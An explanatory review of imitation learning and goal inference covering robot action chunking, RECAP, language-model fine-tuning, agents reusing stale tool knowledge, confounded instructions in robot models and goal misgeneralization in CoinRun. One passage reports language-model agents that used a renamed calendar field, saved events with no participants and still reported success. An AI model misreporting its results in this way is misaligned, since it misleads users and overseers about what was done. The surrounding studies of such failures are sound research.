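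Many robot arms come close to meeting the first assumption. The policy sets a target for the hand, and a separate fast controller moves it there and corrects small deviations. Zhang and colleagues tested such an arm on a simulated tool-hanging task, using policies trained on 100 demonstrations from a program that was given the exact positions of everything. Training a policy to predict more actions made only a small difference, but executing more of them before the next observation greatly increased success. On the simulated half-cheetah, which has no such controller, chunking severely hurt performance.

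For unstable machines, they propose changing the demonstrations. The experimenters add random disturbances to some of the expert's movements but record the actions the expert intended. The recordings then include recoveries, much as Pomerleau's shifted road images did. On the half-cheetah, this worked about as well as DAgger and didn't require running the learner and then returning to the expert. But disturbing a robot's movements may be a bad idea when it is handling something delicate.

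### Acting on an older observation

In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (August 2026), Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues challenged the idea that robots need to carry out whole chunks. They tested delayed policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on camera images from several steps earlier. The table shows success rates on Libero-90, a collection of 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, and on two harder tasks from another collection, Robomimic.

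| Tasks | One action from the current image | Action chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Robomimic, hanging a tool | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |
| Robomimic, moving an object with two arms | 3.3% | 12.6% | 7.9% | 12.1% |

On Libero-90, policies that predicted each action from an image taken a fixed number of steps earlier did better than policies that used action chunking, partly because demonstrators pause. When they opened a drawer, they stopped for several steps at the handle, perhaps to make sure of their grip. A policy that sees only the current image can't tell how long the hand has been still. A policy given an image from before the pause can learn that the hand should start pulling several steps later. Across the 90 tasks, the demonstrators' actions were easiest to predict from the image ten steps earlier.

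Pauses can't be the whole explanation, because chunking also helped a lot on some tasks where the current image was enough to predict the action. Lazzati and colleagues suggest that an older image also looks more like the demonstrations, because a robot that is drifting off course had drifted less a few steps ago. They proved that, on machines that respond smoothly, chunks and delays reduce the worst-case growth of errors by the same amount. The policy must still predict the demonstrator's action accurately from the older image.

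A fixed delay fell well short of chunking on the Robomimic tasks. A policy that predicts 20 actions at once learns to predict each action from 20 different earlier moments, and chunking uses many of these predictions in turn. Lazzati and colleagues compare this to an ensemble, a group of models whose combined predictions are more reliable than a typical member's. When they picked a delay at random at every step, the policy nearly matched chunking. Combining several separately trained networks did better than ordinary chunking, raising success on the two-arm task to 41.5%.

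They also tested a real robot arm on three tasks, such as taking bread out of a toaster, with 50 attempts per method on each task. A fixed delay again helped but generally did worse than chunking, while random delays matched or beat chunking.

This explanation partly agrees with the stability account, since in both the trouble comes from reacting at every step to situations the policy's own errors have produced. They differ on whether the robot has to carry out a chunk of actions without interruption. Lazzati and colleagues' results show that it often doesn't, but they don't refute the stability account. Zhang and colleagues' demonstrations came from a program that chose each action from the current state alone, so human pauses can't explain why chunking helped there.

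The number of actions the robot takes per second also matters. Lazzati and colleagues ran their main experiments at 15 to 20 actions per second. At 50 to 60, delays no longer matched chunking, possibly because people don't update their movements that often, so consecutive actions belong together. Large robot models can run at such rates. For example, π0 controls robots at up to 50 actions per second.

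### Where copying stops being enough

Robot models trained to copy demonstrations often level off at around 80% success, according to the Stanford slides, while a robot working alone may need more than 99%. A robot that attempts 50 tasks a day fails ten times a day on average at 80% success, and once every two days at 99%.

Physical Intelligence's *π\*0.6* (2025), which announces a model designed to close this gap, attributes much of the unreliability to compounding errors. It also notes that a cloned robot is limited by its demonstrators' speed and skill, and doesn't improve with experience. Training the robot to copy its own attempts wouldn't help, because it would copy its mistakes too. It needs some information about which attempts, or which parts of them, went well.

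Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026), in *π\*0.6*, the full account of the model, call their method RECAP. It works as follows:

1. Train a model on demonstrations, then let it attempt the task. A person labels each attempt as a success or a failure, and may take over during some attempts to correct a mistake.
2. Train a second network, called a value function, to predict from the camera images how many steps remain until the task is done. Failed attempts get a large penalty.
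3. Use these predictions to label each stretch of movement as better or worse than expected.
4. Train the model again on all the recordings, with the label as an extra input. In use, always set the label to "positive".

Suppose the value function predicts that a half-folded shirt needs another 100 steps. Fifty steps later, it predicts that 30 remain. The robot is now on course to take 80 steps instead of 100, so those 50 steps went better than expected by 20 steps. If the robot had crumpled the shirt and now needed 90 more steps, the result would have been 40 steps worse than expected. RECAP chooses the label by comparing this difference with a threshold for the task. Movements from human corrections always get the positive label.

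The value function can also help find the cause of a failure. A robot may struggle to fit the coffee holder into an espresso machine because it picked the holder up at a bad angle. The failure appears only at the machine, but a good value function predicts the problem as soon as the robot has the wrong grip.

RECAP is still close to behavioral cloning. It uses supervised learning to train the model to reproduce recorded movements, including bad ones, with a label that distinguishes the good from the bad. This keeps most of the practical advantages of cloning, but engineers now also have to run the robot and judge the results.

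Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on folding laundry, assembling cardboard boxes and making espresso. The comparison model had learned from demonstrations of each task but not from its own attempts. RECAP more than doubled successful completions per hour for espresso and for a varied set of laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. The final success rate was above 90% on every task except the varied laundry. The robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours without stopping.

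Some of this improvement could have come from having more data. To check, Amin and colleagues removed the robot's independent attempts from the training data for folding T-shirts and shorts, leaving the demonstrations and corrections, and the results got worse. They also tried two other reinforcement learning methods on the full data, and both did much worse than RECAP. In a separate test, they laid T-shirts out in a way that often led the earlier model to fold them incorrectly. After two rounds of 600 attempts without human corrections, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

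The robots were mostly trained and tested in the same setting, so the figures measure how well they mastered a task in one place more than how well they would cope with a new one. People also had to label the outcomes and reset the scene after attempts. For box assembly, each round required 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 with human corrections.

These gains don't conflict with Foster and colleagues' proof that asking an expert for corrections brings no general improvement, because the learner in that proof receives no information about how well it performed. RECAP adds that information, which is how a robot can become faster than the people it copied.

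However, the outcomes don't show what the demonstrators wanted, and RECAP isn't designed to infer it. Engineers chose a reward that favors finishing the task and doing so quickly. If demonstrators folded a sweater slowly to avoid snagging it, the time penalty would favor faster folding. The robot would learn to protect the sweater only if the people labeling the attempts counted a snag as a failure.

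### Later methods still start from copying

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, April 2026) introduced Physical Intelligence's next model. The model's training data includes failures and other low-quality episodes, with notes that describe each episode. Kadam and Parsa report that these notes, together with pictures of intermediate goals, let the model benefit from poor recordings that might otherwise make it worse. The model has also folded laundry on a type of robot it had no laundry demonstrations for.

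The Stanford slides describe several ways to learn from fewer attempts. One leaves the cloned model unchanged and trains a small network to choose the noise from which diffusion starts, since different noise leads to different movements. This method took 65 attempts in one experiment and, by the slides' estimate, needs about a hundredth as much data as standard reinforcement learning.

Another method, EXPO-FT, trains a small network to edit the cloned model's movements. The robot compares several original and edited movements and carries out the one with the highest predicted value. EXPO-FT was more reliable than further supervised training or DAgger after an average of about 19 minutes of robot experience. The large model still learns by imitation, but from the robot's successful attempts as well as the demonstrations.

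## Language models: what copying text teaches about goals

Language models learn to write by behavioral cloning too. The situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token in an enormous collection of documents, and the demonstrators are the people who wrote them. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3, which learned from more than 15 trillion tokens.

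Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on example responses to prompts. In one example from Zeng and colleagues, a student asks how to answer a professor about a late assignment, and the demonstration is a polite apology that promises a new deadline. Training maximizes the sum of the log probabilities of the response's tokens, the same objective used to train a car or robot by behavioral cloning.

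*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as a decision process in which only the reward is missing. For example, a recorded apology doesn't show whether it is a good answer because it is polite or because it is short.

Predicting text well can still depend on inferring the writer's goal. The next line of a complaint depends on whether the writer wants a refund or a replacement, so a model that infers which one will predict better than a model that doesn't. But reproducing the writer's spelling mistakes also improves prediction, and the training objective doesn't distinguish inferring goals from copying mistakes.

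### Why mistakes compound less in text

Adding a token always has a predictable result, and a fixed vocabulary lets a language model match the demonstrator's actions exactly. Pretraining covers a huge variety of situations, including texts in which someone makes a mistake and then corrects it. A model that has written something wrong can often correct it in the next sentence, whereas a robot that drops an egg can't undo the mistake.

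Long answers are still risky. If a model has a 0.1% chance of a mistake at each token, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 63% chance of containing at least one. In an essay that may mean one clumsy phrase, but in a calculation every later step can depend on the wrong number. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Sinha and colleagues in which models made more errors after seeing their own earlier errors. This is somewhat expected of a cloned policy, since a human text with several errors probably contains more.

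Language model agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, lose some of these advantages because they may not know what a tool will do and can't always undo the result.

### A reward inside a cloned model

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove that supervised fine-tuning is also a special case of inverse Q-learning, a type of inverse reinforcement learning. Their argument starts from the scores that a language model computes for every possible next token. If $Q(s,a)$ is the score of token $a$ after text $s$, the model's probabilities are

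$$\pi(a \mid s) = e^{Q(s,a) - V(s)}, \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)}$$

This is Boltzmann rationality, with $Q$ as the value of each token and $V$ as the value of the text so far. A token's value should equal its immediate reward plus the value of the resulting text $s'$, so the reward is $r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s')$.

Inverse Q-learning looks for scores that make the demonstrator's total reward as high as possible compared with $V(s_0)$, the value of the prompt to an agent that pursues the same reward. When we add up the rewards over a whole response and give the finished text a value of zero, the $V$ terms rearrange to give

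$$\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) - V(s_0) = \sum_t \big[Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)\big] = \sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The right-hand side is the fine-tuning objective, so the two methods choose the same scores. The proof assumes that later tokens count as much as earlier ones and that there is no extra penalty on the reward.

But the scores don't determine a single reward. Adding 5 to the score of every token at one point in a text leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it lowers the reward of the token before that point by 5 and raises the reward of the token after it by 5. Li and colleagues use this freedom to remove $V$, which leaves the log probability of each token as its reward.

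A model trained on that reward would learn to stop early, because log probabilities are never positive and every extra token can only lower the total. Li and colleagues therefore subtract the log probability given by a copy of the model saved halfway through fine-tuning. A token whose probability rose from 0.3 to 0.6 in the second half of fine-tuning gets a reward of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, and one whose probability fell from 0.2 to 0.1 gets −0.69.

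The researchers illustrate this with a question about someone who earns $10 an hour for 40 hours and 1.2 times that rate for five hours of overtime, for a total of $460. They altered a correct solution so that it used 2.2 instead of 1.2 as the overtime multiplier. The first digit of "2.2" got a low reward, while most of the other tokens kept about the same reward.

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 100,000 examples, had each model write its own responses to the same prompts, and trained it further to increase the total reward. Another language model, GPT-4o, compared responses from before and after this further training on three sets of prompts. The further-trained models won 55% to 67% of the comparisons, with ties counting as half a win. Without the halfway copy, they won 40% to 51%.

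It is doubtful whether this reward is an inferred goal. The evidence that it is one is that it can score responses nobody demonstrated, and that it identified the wrong number in the overtime calculation. But the same construction produces a reward from any cloned model, so a model that had learned to copy spelling mistakes would yield a reward for spelling mistakes.

An estimate of how much a driver dislikes each minute of travel is useful when roadworks change the travel times. Text has no equivalent of roadworks, and the reward comes from the same network as the policy. The reward also depends on when the engineers saved the comparison copy. Copies from about halfway through training worked best, although the demonstrators' goals were the same throughout. The reward seems closer to a record of what fine-tuning changed than to an account of what the demonstrators wanted. Training on it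 may help mainly by pushing the model further in the same direction while it practices on its own responses.

Li and colleagues also prove that the error in the reward is at most a fixed multiple of the error in the policy. Their proof requires a penalty on the reward, which is absent from the equivalence with fine-tuning.

### When many answers are correct

A mathematics problem can have millions of correct solutions that differ in method, wording or punctuation, but a student needs only one. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that a learner can sometimes answer correctly even when it cannot match the demonstrator.

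Suppose a teacher tossed a coin once for each question in a geography quiz to decide whether to always answer it in kilometers or in miles. A learner who has seen some of the answers can't predict the unit for a new question. But if the marking scheme accepts both units, a learner who knows the distances can get every question right.

The guarantee that Foster and colleagues proved for cloning requires the demonstrator's policy to belong to a limited set. For 100 quiz questions, that set would have to include $2^{100}$ patterns of units. Joshi and colleagues instead assume that the reward function, here the marking scheme, belongs to a limited set, and they let the demonstrator choose among the correct answers in any way. They show that this assumption is weaker if the demonstrator always answers correctly.

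Maximizing the probability of the demonstrations can fail under this assumption. Suppose the marking scheme is either strict, accepting only kilometers, or lenient, accepting both kilometers and miles. It is in fact strict, so every demonstration is in kilometers, which fits both schemes. If training can produce any policy that either scheme allows, it may produce one that answers the demonstrated questions in kilometers and new ones in miles, since that policy fits the demonstrations perfectly. A learner that took both schemes into account would use kilometers, which both accept.

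In practice, a network trained only on answers in kilometers would almost certainly keep using kilometers. The example shows only that the objective doesn't guarantee this.

Allowing fewer policies doesn't solve the problem. Suppose training considers one policy for each scheme, which picks at random among the answers that scheme accepts. The true scheme accepts 11 answers, a false one accepts 10, and they have only one answer in common. If the demonstrator always gives that answer, its probability is 1/10 under the false scheme's policy and 1/11 under the true scheme's. Training therefore picks the false scheme's policy no matter how many demonstrations it has, and that policy is right 10% of the time.

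Joshi and colleagues' own method works as follows:

1. Give every candidate scheme a weight of 1.
2. For each question, choose the answer with the most support, counting the total weight of the schemes that accept it.
3. Look at the demonstrator's answer, and discard every scheme that rejects it.
4. Double the weight of each remaining scheme that rejects the learner's answer.

The learner never finds out whether its own answers are right, but its answer always has at least as much support as the demonstrator's. The weight added in step 4 therefore can't exceed the weight discarded in step 3, so the total weight never rises above its starting value, the number of schemes. Each mistake doubles the weight of the true scheme. With a million schemes, the learner can make at most 19 mistakes, because a 20th would push that weight above the total. Without the doubling, it could make almost half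 a million mistakes in the worst case.

This is a form of goal inference, but the learner looks for an answer that is acceptable under as many of the likely goals as possible, so it doesn't have to commit to one. The guarantee requires the true scheme to be among the candidates and every demonstration to be correct. A more general version allows imperfect demonstrators and is meant to do about as well as they do, but it can need many more examples.

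The method is far from practical for training language models because it keeps a separate weight for every candidate. If every possible setting of a network with a billion 32-bit parameters were a candidate, there would be $2^{32{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ candidates.

### Changing the rules after training

Reinforcement learning also rewards correct answers rather than particular wording. But the model doesn't have to infer the goal, because engineers supply it, for example as a program that checks the answer. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) by training a model under one set of rules and testing it under another.

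In a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions such as "north" and then had to use relative ones such as "left". The prompt stated the new rules each time. The table shows results for the text-only versions of the tasks. The starting model had already received some fine-tuning. The navigation figures are the share of individual steps that were correct.

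| Task under the new rules | Starting model | After more fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Navigation | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) found out why fine-tuning almost destroyed an ability the model already had. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, they tested models on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The demonstrations always used the words "up", "down", "left" and "right". When the prompt renamed the moves, for example as numbers, the fine-tuned models' success rate fell to zero.

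The researchers then tested the models on puzzles where the prompt asked for the new names but the program still accepted only the old ones. The models solved at least 90% of them, so they could still push the boxes but ignored the instruction about what to call the moves. That instruction had never changed in training, so paying attention to it had never improved their predictions.

Lin and colleagues fixed this by naming the moves with random words in each demonstration and explaining the words in the prompt. They also tried adding written reasoning (a chain of thought) to the demonstrations. The table shows one model's success on Sokoban.

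| Training | Original puzzles | Renamed moves, average of three tests | Larger grid with two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98% | 0% | 19% |
| Answers, varied names | 91% | 88% | 9% |
| Reasoning | 100% | 58% | 28% |
| Reasoning, varied names | 100% | 98% | 40% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 67% | 10% |

Varied names taught the model to read the instructions but did not help it solve harder puzzles, while reasoning helped with both. A model that copies demonstrations can therefore handle changed rules if the demonstrations include rule changes.

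The comparison with reinforcement learning is less convincing. The fine-tuned model was copying reasoning that another model had already learned through reinforcement learning on the same tasks, and the researchers kept only that model's correct answers. The reinforcement learning results may also have been unusually poor, since a second model trained this way solved only 43% of even the original puzzles. On the five-card version of the card game, which was the hardest, that second model did better with reinforcement learning than with any kind of fine-tuning.

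*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) also questions the earlier evidence, because Chu and colleagues' demonstrations had no long chains of thought and the models in another well-known comparison were trained only briefly.

### Agents that repeat what worked

A language model can also learn from examples in its prompt, without further training. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) gave a model ten of its own earlier programs for a coding problem. With these examples, 34% of its new programs had the same structure as one of the ten, compared with 16% without them.

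Scores for the earlier programs made little difference. With true scores attached, 3.0% of new attempts repeated the best program and 2.5% repeated the worst. Showing earlier attempts improved performance even when the researchers reversed the scores, so that the worst attempts looked best. Many of the tests used small models, and larger ones may make better use of scores.

Xu and colleagues tested whether agents adapt when a tool changes. An agent first scheduled a calendar event and listed the participants in a field called "attendees". The researchers then renamed the field "guests" and asked for another event. The tool's description listed the new name, but agents often used the old one. When this happened, the calendar ignored the unknown field and saved an event with no participants. It still accepted the request, and the agent reported success.

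Across six models and several kinds of change, agents with outdated experience did worse than agents with none. In one set of tests, the documentation didn't explain what a number meant, such as whether priority 1 was the highest or the lowest. Agents without experience succeeded 63% of the time, those with valid experience 100%, and those with outdated experience 23%. In other tests, agents with more experience did worse after a change, succeeding 46% of the time with one earlier task and 26% with ten.

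The agents nearly always put the right content in the new request, such as the right participants, so they had understood what the user wanted this time. They copied only the method, without checking that it still worked.

Telling the models that the service had changed raised their success rate only from 46% to 50%. Instructing them to check the saved result and correct any errors raised it to 91%, but they took more than twice as many steps as the task needed when their experience was valid.

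Copying could also help agents succeed despite the change. When the researchers wrote the earlier task themselves and included a step that checked the result, 84% of agents checked their own work and 88% succeeded. Without that step, 17% checked and 58% succeeded. A child who copied such a step from an adult might seem to be overimitating, because the check does nothing as long as the tool works.

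Another remedy is to store the purpose of each step along with the action. *SKILL.nb* (El Hattami, Chapados and Pal, 2026) describes a system that does this for website workflows. Each saved step has a stated intent, written instructions, sometimes a piece of code, and tests to run before and after. If a test shows that the code no longer fits the page, the agent follows the instructions or works from the intent alone.

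El Hattami and colleagues had agents learn workflows on one version of GitLab, a site for managing software projects, and reuse them on two later versions. With the old workflows, the memory system SKILL.nb did 1.7 percentage points worse on one later version, and 0.6 points better on the other, than when it learned afresh on that version. Other memory systems did 10.6 to 14.4 points worse with the old workflows.

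Systems that learn from recordings of people using a computer differ in the same way. *AppAgent-Claw* (2026) describes a system that replays a workflow the user has demonstrated once, assuming the same machine and a similar window layout. *ShowUI-Aloha* (2026) instead turns the recording into a description of what the person did and why, so the agent can handle a changed layout or an unexpected dialog box.

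Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Domain Demo-to-Code via Neurosymbolic Counterfactual Reasoning*, tested robots that write their own control programs after watching a video. In one example, a person puts a magnetic hook and a box of screws in a drawer. When the robot starts, the hook is already in the drawer and the screws are scattered over the table, too small for its gripper. A program that followed the video directly would try to pick up the screws one by one. Kim and colleagues' system simulates the demonstrated steps in the new scene, finds the ones that would fail and looks for replacements. Here it takes the hook out of the drawer and uses the magnet to gather the screws.

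The system improved the success rate by an average of 31% over the strongest alternative. But it takes its target from the final state in the video, so it is closer to result emulation than to goal emulation. If the person had put the screws away to keep them from a toddler, and the drawer in the robot's room had no lock, the system would still put them in the drawer.

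## When demonstrations fit two goals: robots that ignore instructions and an agent that ignores a coin

A video of someone putting screws in a drawer fits at least two goals, a tidy table and a safe toddler. More videos of the same kind would not help a learner choose between them. Suppose a robot learns from 100 demonstrations in which a person chooses between two mugs and takes the red one, which is always on the left. "Take the red mug" and "take the left mug" predict the same movement every time. By Bayes' rule, each demonstration multiplies the odds between the two goals by how much likelier it is under one than under the other. Here that ratio is always 1, so a learner that starts with even odds still has even odds after all 100 demonstrations. Goals that fit every demonstration equally well are called confounded goals.

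Now the person swaps the mugs and takes the red one, on the right. If people take the mug they want 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time, this choice is $0.95/0.05 = 19$ times likelier if the goal was the red mug. Even odds become 19 to 1, a probability of 95%. A learner that initially thought "left" ten times likelier than "red" would move to 19 to 10 in favor of red, or 66%, and a second swapped demonstration would take it to 97%. (Some ambiguities are worse, and no further demonstration can remove them.)

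Behavioral cloning doesn't compare goals in this way. A policy that always reaches to the left matches 100 of the 101 demonstrations, and training may never improve on it.

### Succeeding without the instruction

The obvious remedy is to tell the robot which mug to take. Vision-language-action models receive a written instruction with every demonstration, but it can only help if it adds something to what the camera shows. *APT* (2026) gives a short proof of this. Let $v$ be the camera image, $\ell$ the instruction and $a$ the action, and let $H$ be entropy, a measure of uncertainty on which a fair coin toss counts as one bit. Then

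$$H(a \mid v) - H(a \mid v, \ell) \le H(\ell \mid v)$$

The left side is how much the instruction improves the prediction of the action when the image is known. The right side is how uncertain the instruction is, given the image. If 99% of the recordings in a kitchen come with one instruction and 1% with another, the right side is about 0.08 bits, so a model that ignores instructions predicts actions almost as well as one that uses them. With two equally common instructions, the right side would be 1 bit.

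In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by comparing a model trained on camera images alone with the same kind of model trained with instructions. The table shows both models' success rates on two collections of simulated tasks, RoboCasa and LIBERO.

| Tasks | With instructions | Without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 47.8% | 44.6% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
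| LIBERO Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| LIBERO Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In LIBERO Goal, the same bowls, stove and drawer appear in several tasks, so the image isn't enough to determine the task. In the other three LIBERO sets, each scene has only one task, and the model without instructions did nearly as well as the model with them.

Lian and colleagues conclude that standard models often ignore language. Their comparison doesn't quite show this, because it tests whether a robot can succeed without instructions, not whether a robot given instructions uses them. The model with instructions evidently did use them in LIBERO Goal. A better test is to change the instruction or the scene after training and see what the robot does.

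### Changing the task after training

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, tested three models with such changes. All three score above 90% on the standard LIBERO tasks, which repeat the training tasks with barely visible shifts in the objects' starting positions. When the researchers told a robot to put the salad dressing in a basket but replaced the dressing with a can of alphabet soup, the robot took the soup. When they removed the dressing, it grasped at the air where the bottle had been. It also made nearly the same movements when the instruction was "xxx". Under larger shifts in position or small changes to the task, success rates fell close to zero.

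Some of this behavior is not evidence about goals. A robot that grasps at empty air has memorized a movement, and would fail even if it knew what its user wanted. A robot that does its usual task when told "xxx" is doing what a person might also do after receiving a garbled request in a familiar kitchen.

Giving the robot a sensible instruction for a different task is more revealing. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) kept the LIBERO scenes but gave the robot a new task that was possible in them, such as picking up an object that had previously been in the background. They counted how often the robot did the new task and how often it did the old one.

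| Model | Did the new task | Did the old task |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% | 60.9% |

A robot might do the old task because it lacks the skill for the new one. To test this, Fang and colleagues removed the old task's object from the scene in 15 of the tasks and kept the instructions the same. Average success rose from 20% to 40%, so some of the earlier failures happened because the familiar object was present, not because the robot lacked the skill.

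The closest case to the two mugs is a test in *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). It gave instructions about position (top or bottom) and color (red or blue) in layouts where the two no longer went together. One model, GR00T-N1.6, followed every instruction about position but only 5% of those about color. Ignoring the color words would have made it right about half the time, but it had learned that "red" means "move down" and moved down without checking where the red object was. Instructions therefore don't automatically show a robot which goal is meant, because it has to learn what the words mean from the same confounded demonstrations.

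### How datasets create shortcuts

Robot datasets contain many such coincidences because of how people collect them. An operator usually sets up one scene and repeats one task in it many times. Moving the robot and cameras is a lot of work, so recordings from the same laboratory look alike and differ from those made elsewhere.

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, measured this in Open X-Embodiment, a large public collection of robot recordings. The 27 parts they examined each had far less visual variety than ordinary image datasets, and they hardly overlapped. In a simulator, three models trained on the collection were asked to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one part. All three picked up a Coke can instead, a task found only in another part.

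Suppose two laboratories contribute equally to a dataset and share no camera viewpoints and no objects. The viewpoint then reveals which laboratory made a recording, and this narrows down the object. Xing and colleagues measure the association between viewpoint and object on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (each determines the other). Under these conditions it equals

$$\frac{4}{C + 4}$$

where $C$ is the total variety within the laboratories, found by adding up the entropies of the viewpoints and the objects in each. If each laboratory uses a single viewpoint and a single object, $C$ is zero and the association is 1. If each uses four viewpoints and four objects equally often and in every combination, each of the four entropies is 2 bits, $C$ is 8, and the association falls to one third. More variety keeps lowering it, but it can't reach zero unless the laboratories have some viewpoints or objects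 in common.

The researchers then reproduced the problem on a real robot arm. They trained π0 further on one object filmed from one viewpoint and another object filmed from a second viewpoint. When they asked for the second object from the first viewpoint, the robot often went for the first object, and it succeeded in only 20% of these tests. Adding demonstrations of a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, raised success to 75% and eliminated the mistaken choices. Using software to generate images of each scene from the other viewpoint raised success to 55%.

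The third object is a different remedy from swapping the mugs, because the recordings still never showed either of the first two objects from the other's viewpoint. The model apparently learned from the third object that viewpoint doesn't matter, and applied this to the other two.

Adding variety can also hurt. In a simulation, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint. Success on new combinations of task and viewpoint dropped to zero because the viewpoint now identified the task exactly. Variety helps when viewpoint and task vary independently. Xing and colleagues tested only a few tasks and have not shown that either remedy works on a collection as large as Open X-Embodiment.

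### Making instructions count for more

Collecting new recordings is expensive, so other researchers have tried to get more out of the instructions that existing recordings contain. Lian and colleagues added a bonus during training for actions that make the instruction easier to guess. If a scene contains a mug and a bowl, a movement towards the mug gives away that the instruction was about the mug. The bonus is

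$$\log p(\ell \mid a, v) - \log p(\ell \mid v)$$

or how much better one can guess the instruction from the action and the image together than from the image alone. On simulated tasks that looked unlike the training recordings, average success rose from 55.2% to 66.5%. A real robot arm that had to pick out the right vegetable succeeded in 97 of 120 attempts instead of 71. With a block of a color it had never seen, it succeeded in 9 of 30 attempts instead of 2. The bonus can't supply information that the recordings lack, however. If a scene always comes with the same instruction, the image alone is enough to guess it, and no action can make the guess any better.

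Fang and colleagues changed how the robot uses the trained model without changing the model itself. Their method predicts one movement with the instruction and another without it, then exaggerates the difference. Suppose the hand would move 10 cm to the left without an instruction and 2 cm to the left with one. The instruction has shifted the movement 8 cm to the right. Multiplying this shift by 1.5 makes it 12 cm, so the hand moves 2 cm to the right. When a separate model predicted the movement without instructions, the method raised π0.5's success on the new tasks from 13.2% to 21.7% and cut how often it did the old task from 60.9% to 36.2%. The robot still did the old task more often than the new one.

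A few extra demonstrations helped more. On a real robot, Fang and colleagues gave the π0.5 model 20 demonstrations of each scene's main task and none, one or two of each alternative, such as taking the left one of three identical cups instead of the middle one. Across four alternatives, the robot succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts with no demonstrations of them, 8 with one of each and 22 with two. When the difference was also exaggerated, it succeeded in 8, 20 and 30 attempts, respectively. This roughly fits the mug calculation, in which one or two well-chosen examples outweigh a hundred uninformative ones, although a network needs more than one. Some of the improvement must have come from practice, since a demonstration of reaching left teaches the movement as well as the meaning of "left".

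Two papers from October 2026 suggest that the problem persists. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) describes models that learned two tasks, each with its own visual cue, and followed the cue when it conflicted with the instruction. The cue pushed the models' internal signals towards the wrong task in the early layers, and the later layers corrected this in some models but not others. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) distinguishes instructions about what to do from instructions about how to do it. Even models designed to follow instructions better had trouble with the second kind. If instructions serve mainly as task labels in training, the training does little to teach a robot how "more slowly" or "by the handle" should change its actions.

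### The coin at the end of the level

Confounded goals can also arise without demonstrations. In the best-known example, the learner saw none and received a correct reward throughout training.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent learned by trial and error, earning 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skillfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

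Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, which occurs when an agent keeps its abilities in new circumstances but appears to pursue a different goal from the one its training rewarded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the coin example to explain how AI systems can end up with goals their developers didn't intend. "Get the coin" and "get to the end" earned the same points on every training level, just as "red" and "left" fit every demonstration. Langosco and colleagues compare this with the ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning.

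Counting coins alone would have hidden the mistake, because an agent that runs to the right often hits the coin on the way. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the usual way got the moved coin in 59% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 56%. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive.

"Get to the end" is itself ambiguous, because the agent might have been heading for the wall there or just moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest value to the spot just before the wall. The agent's behavior and its value estimates therefore matched two different goals, both of them wrong.

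In another test, they trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training favored color over shape, so the preference must have come from how the network learns. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to predict such preferences from an agent's training history by offering trained agents two objects and counting how often they choose each.

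A little variety in the training levels helps a lot here too. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels, the agent went for the coin much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere.

### Training on the most revealing levels

Engineers can only add revealing levels if they know which goals their agent might confuse. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) propose a method that finds such levels without this knowledge.

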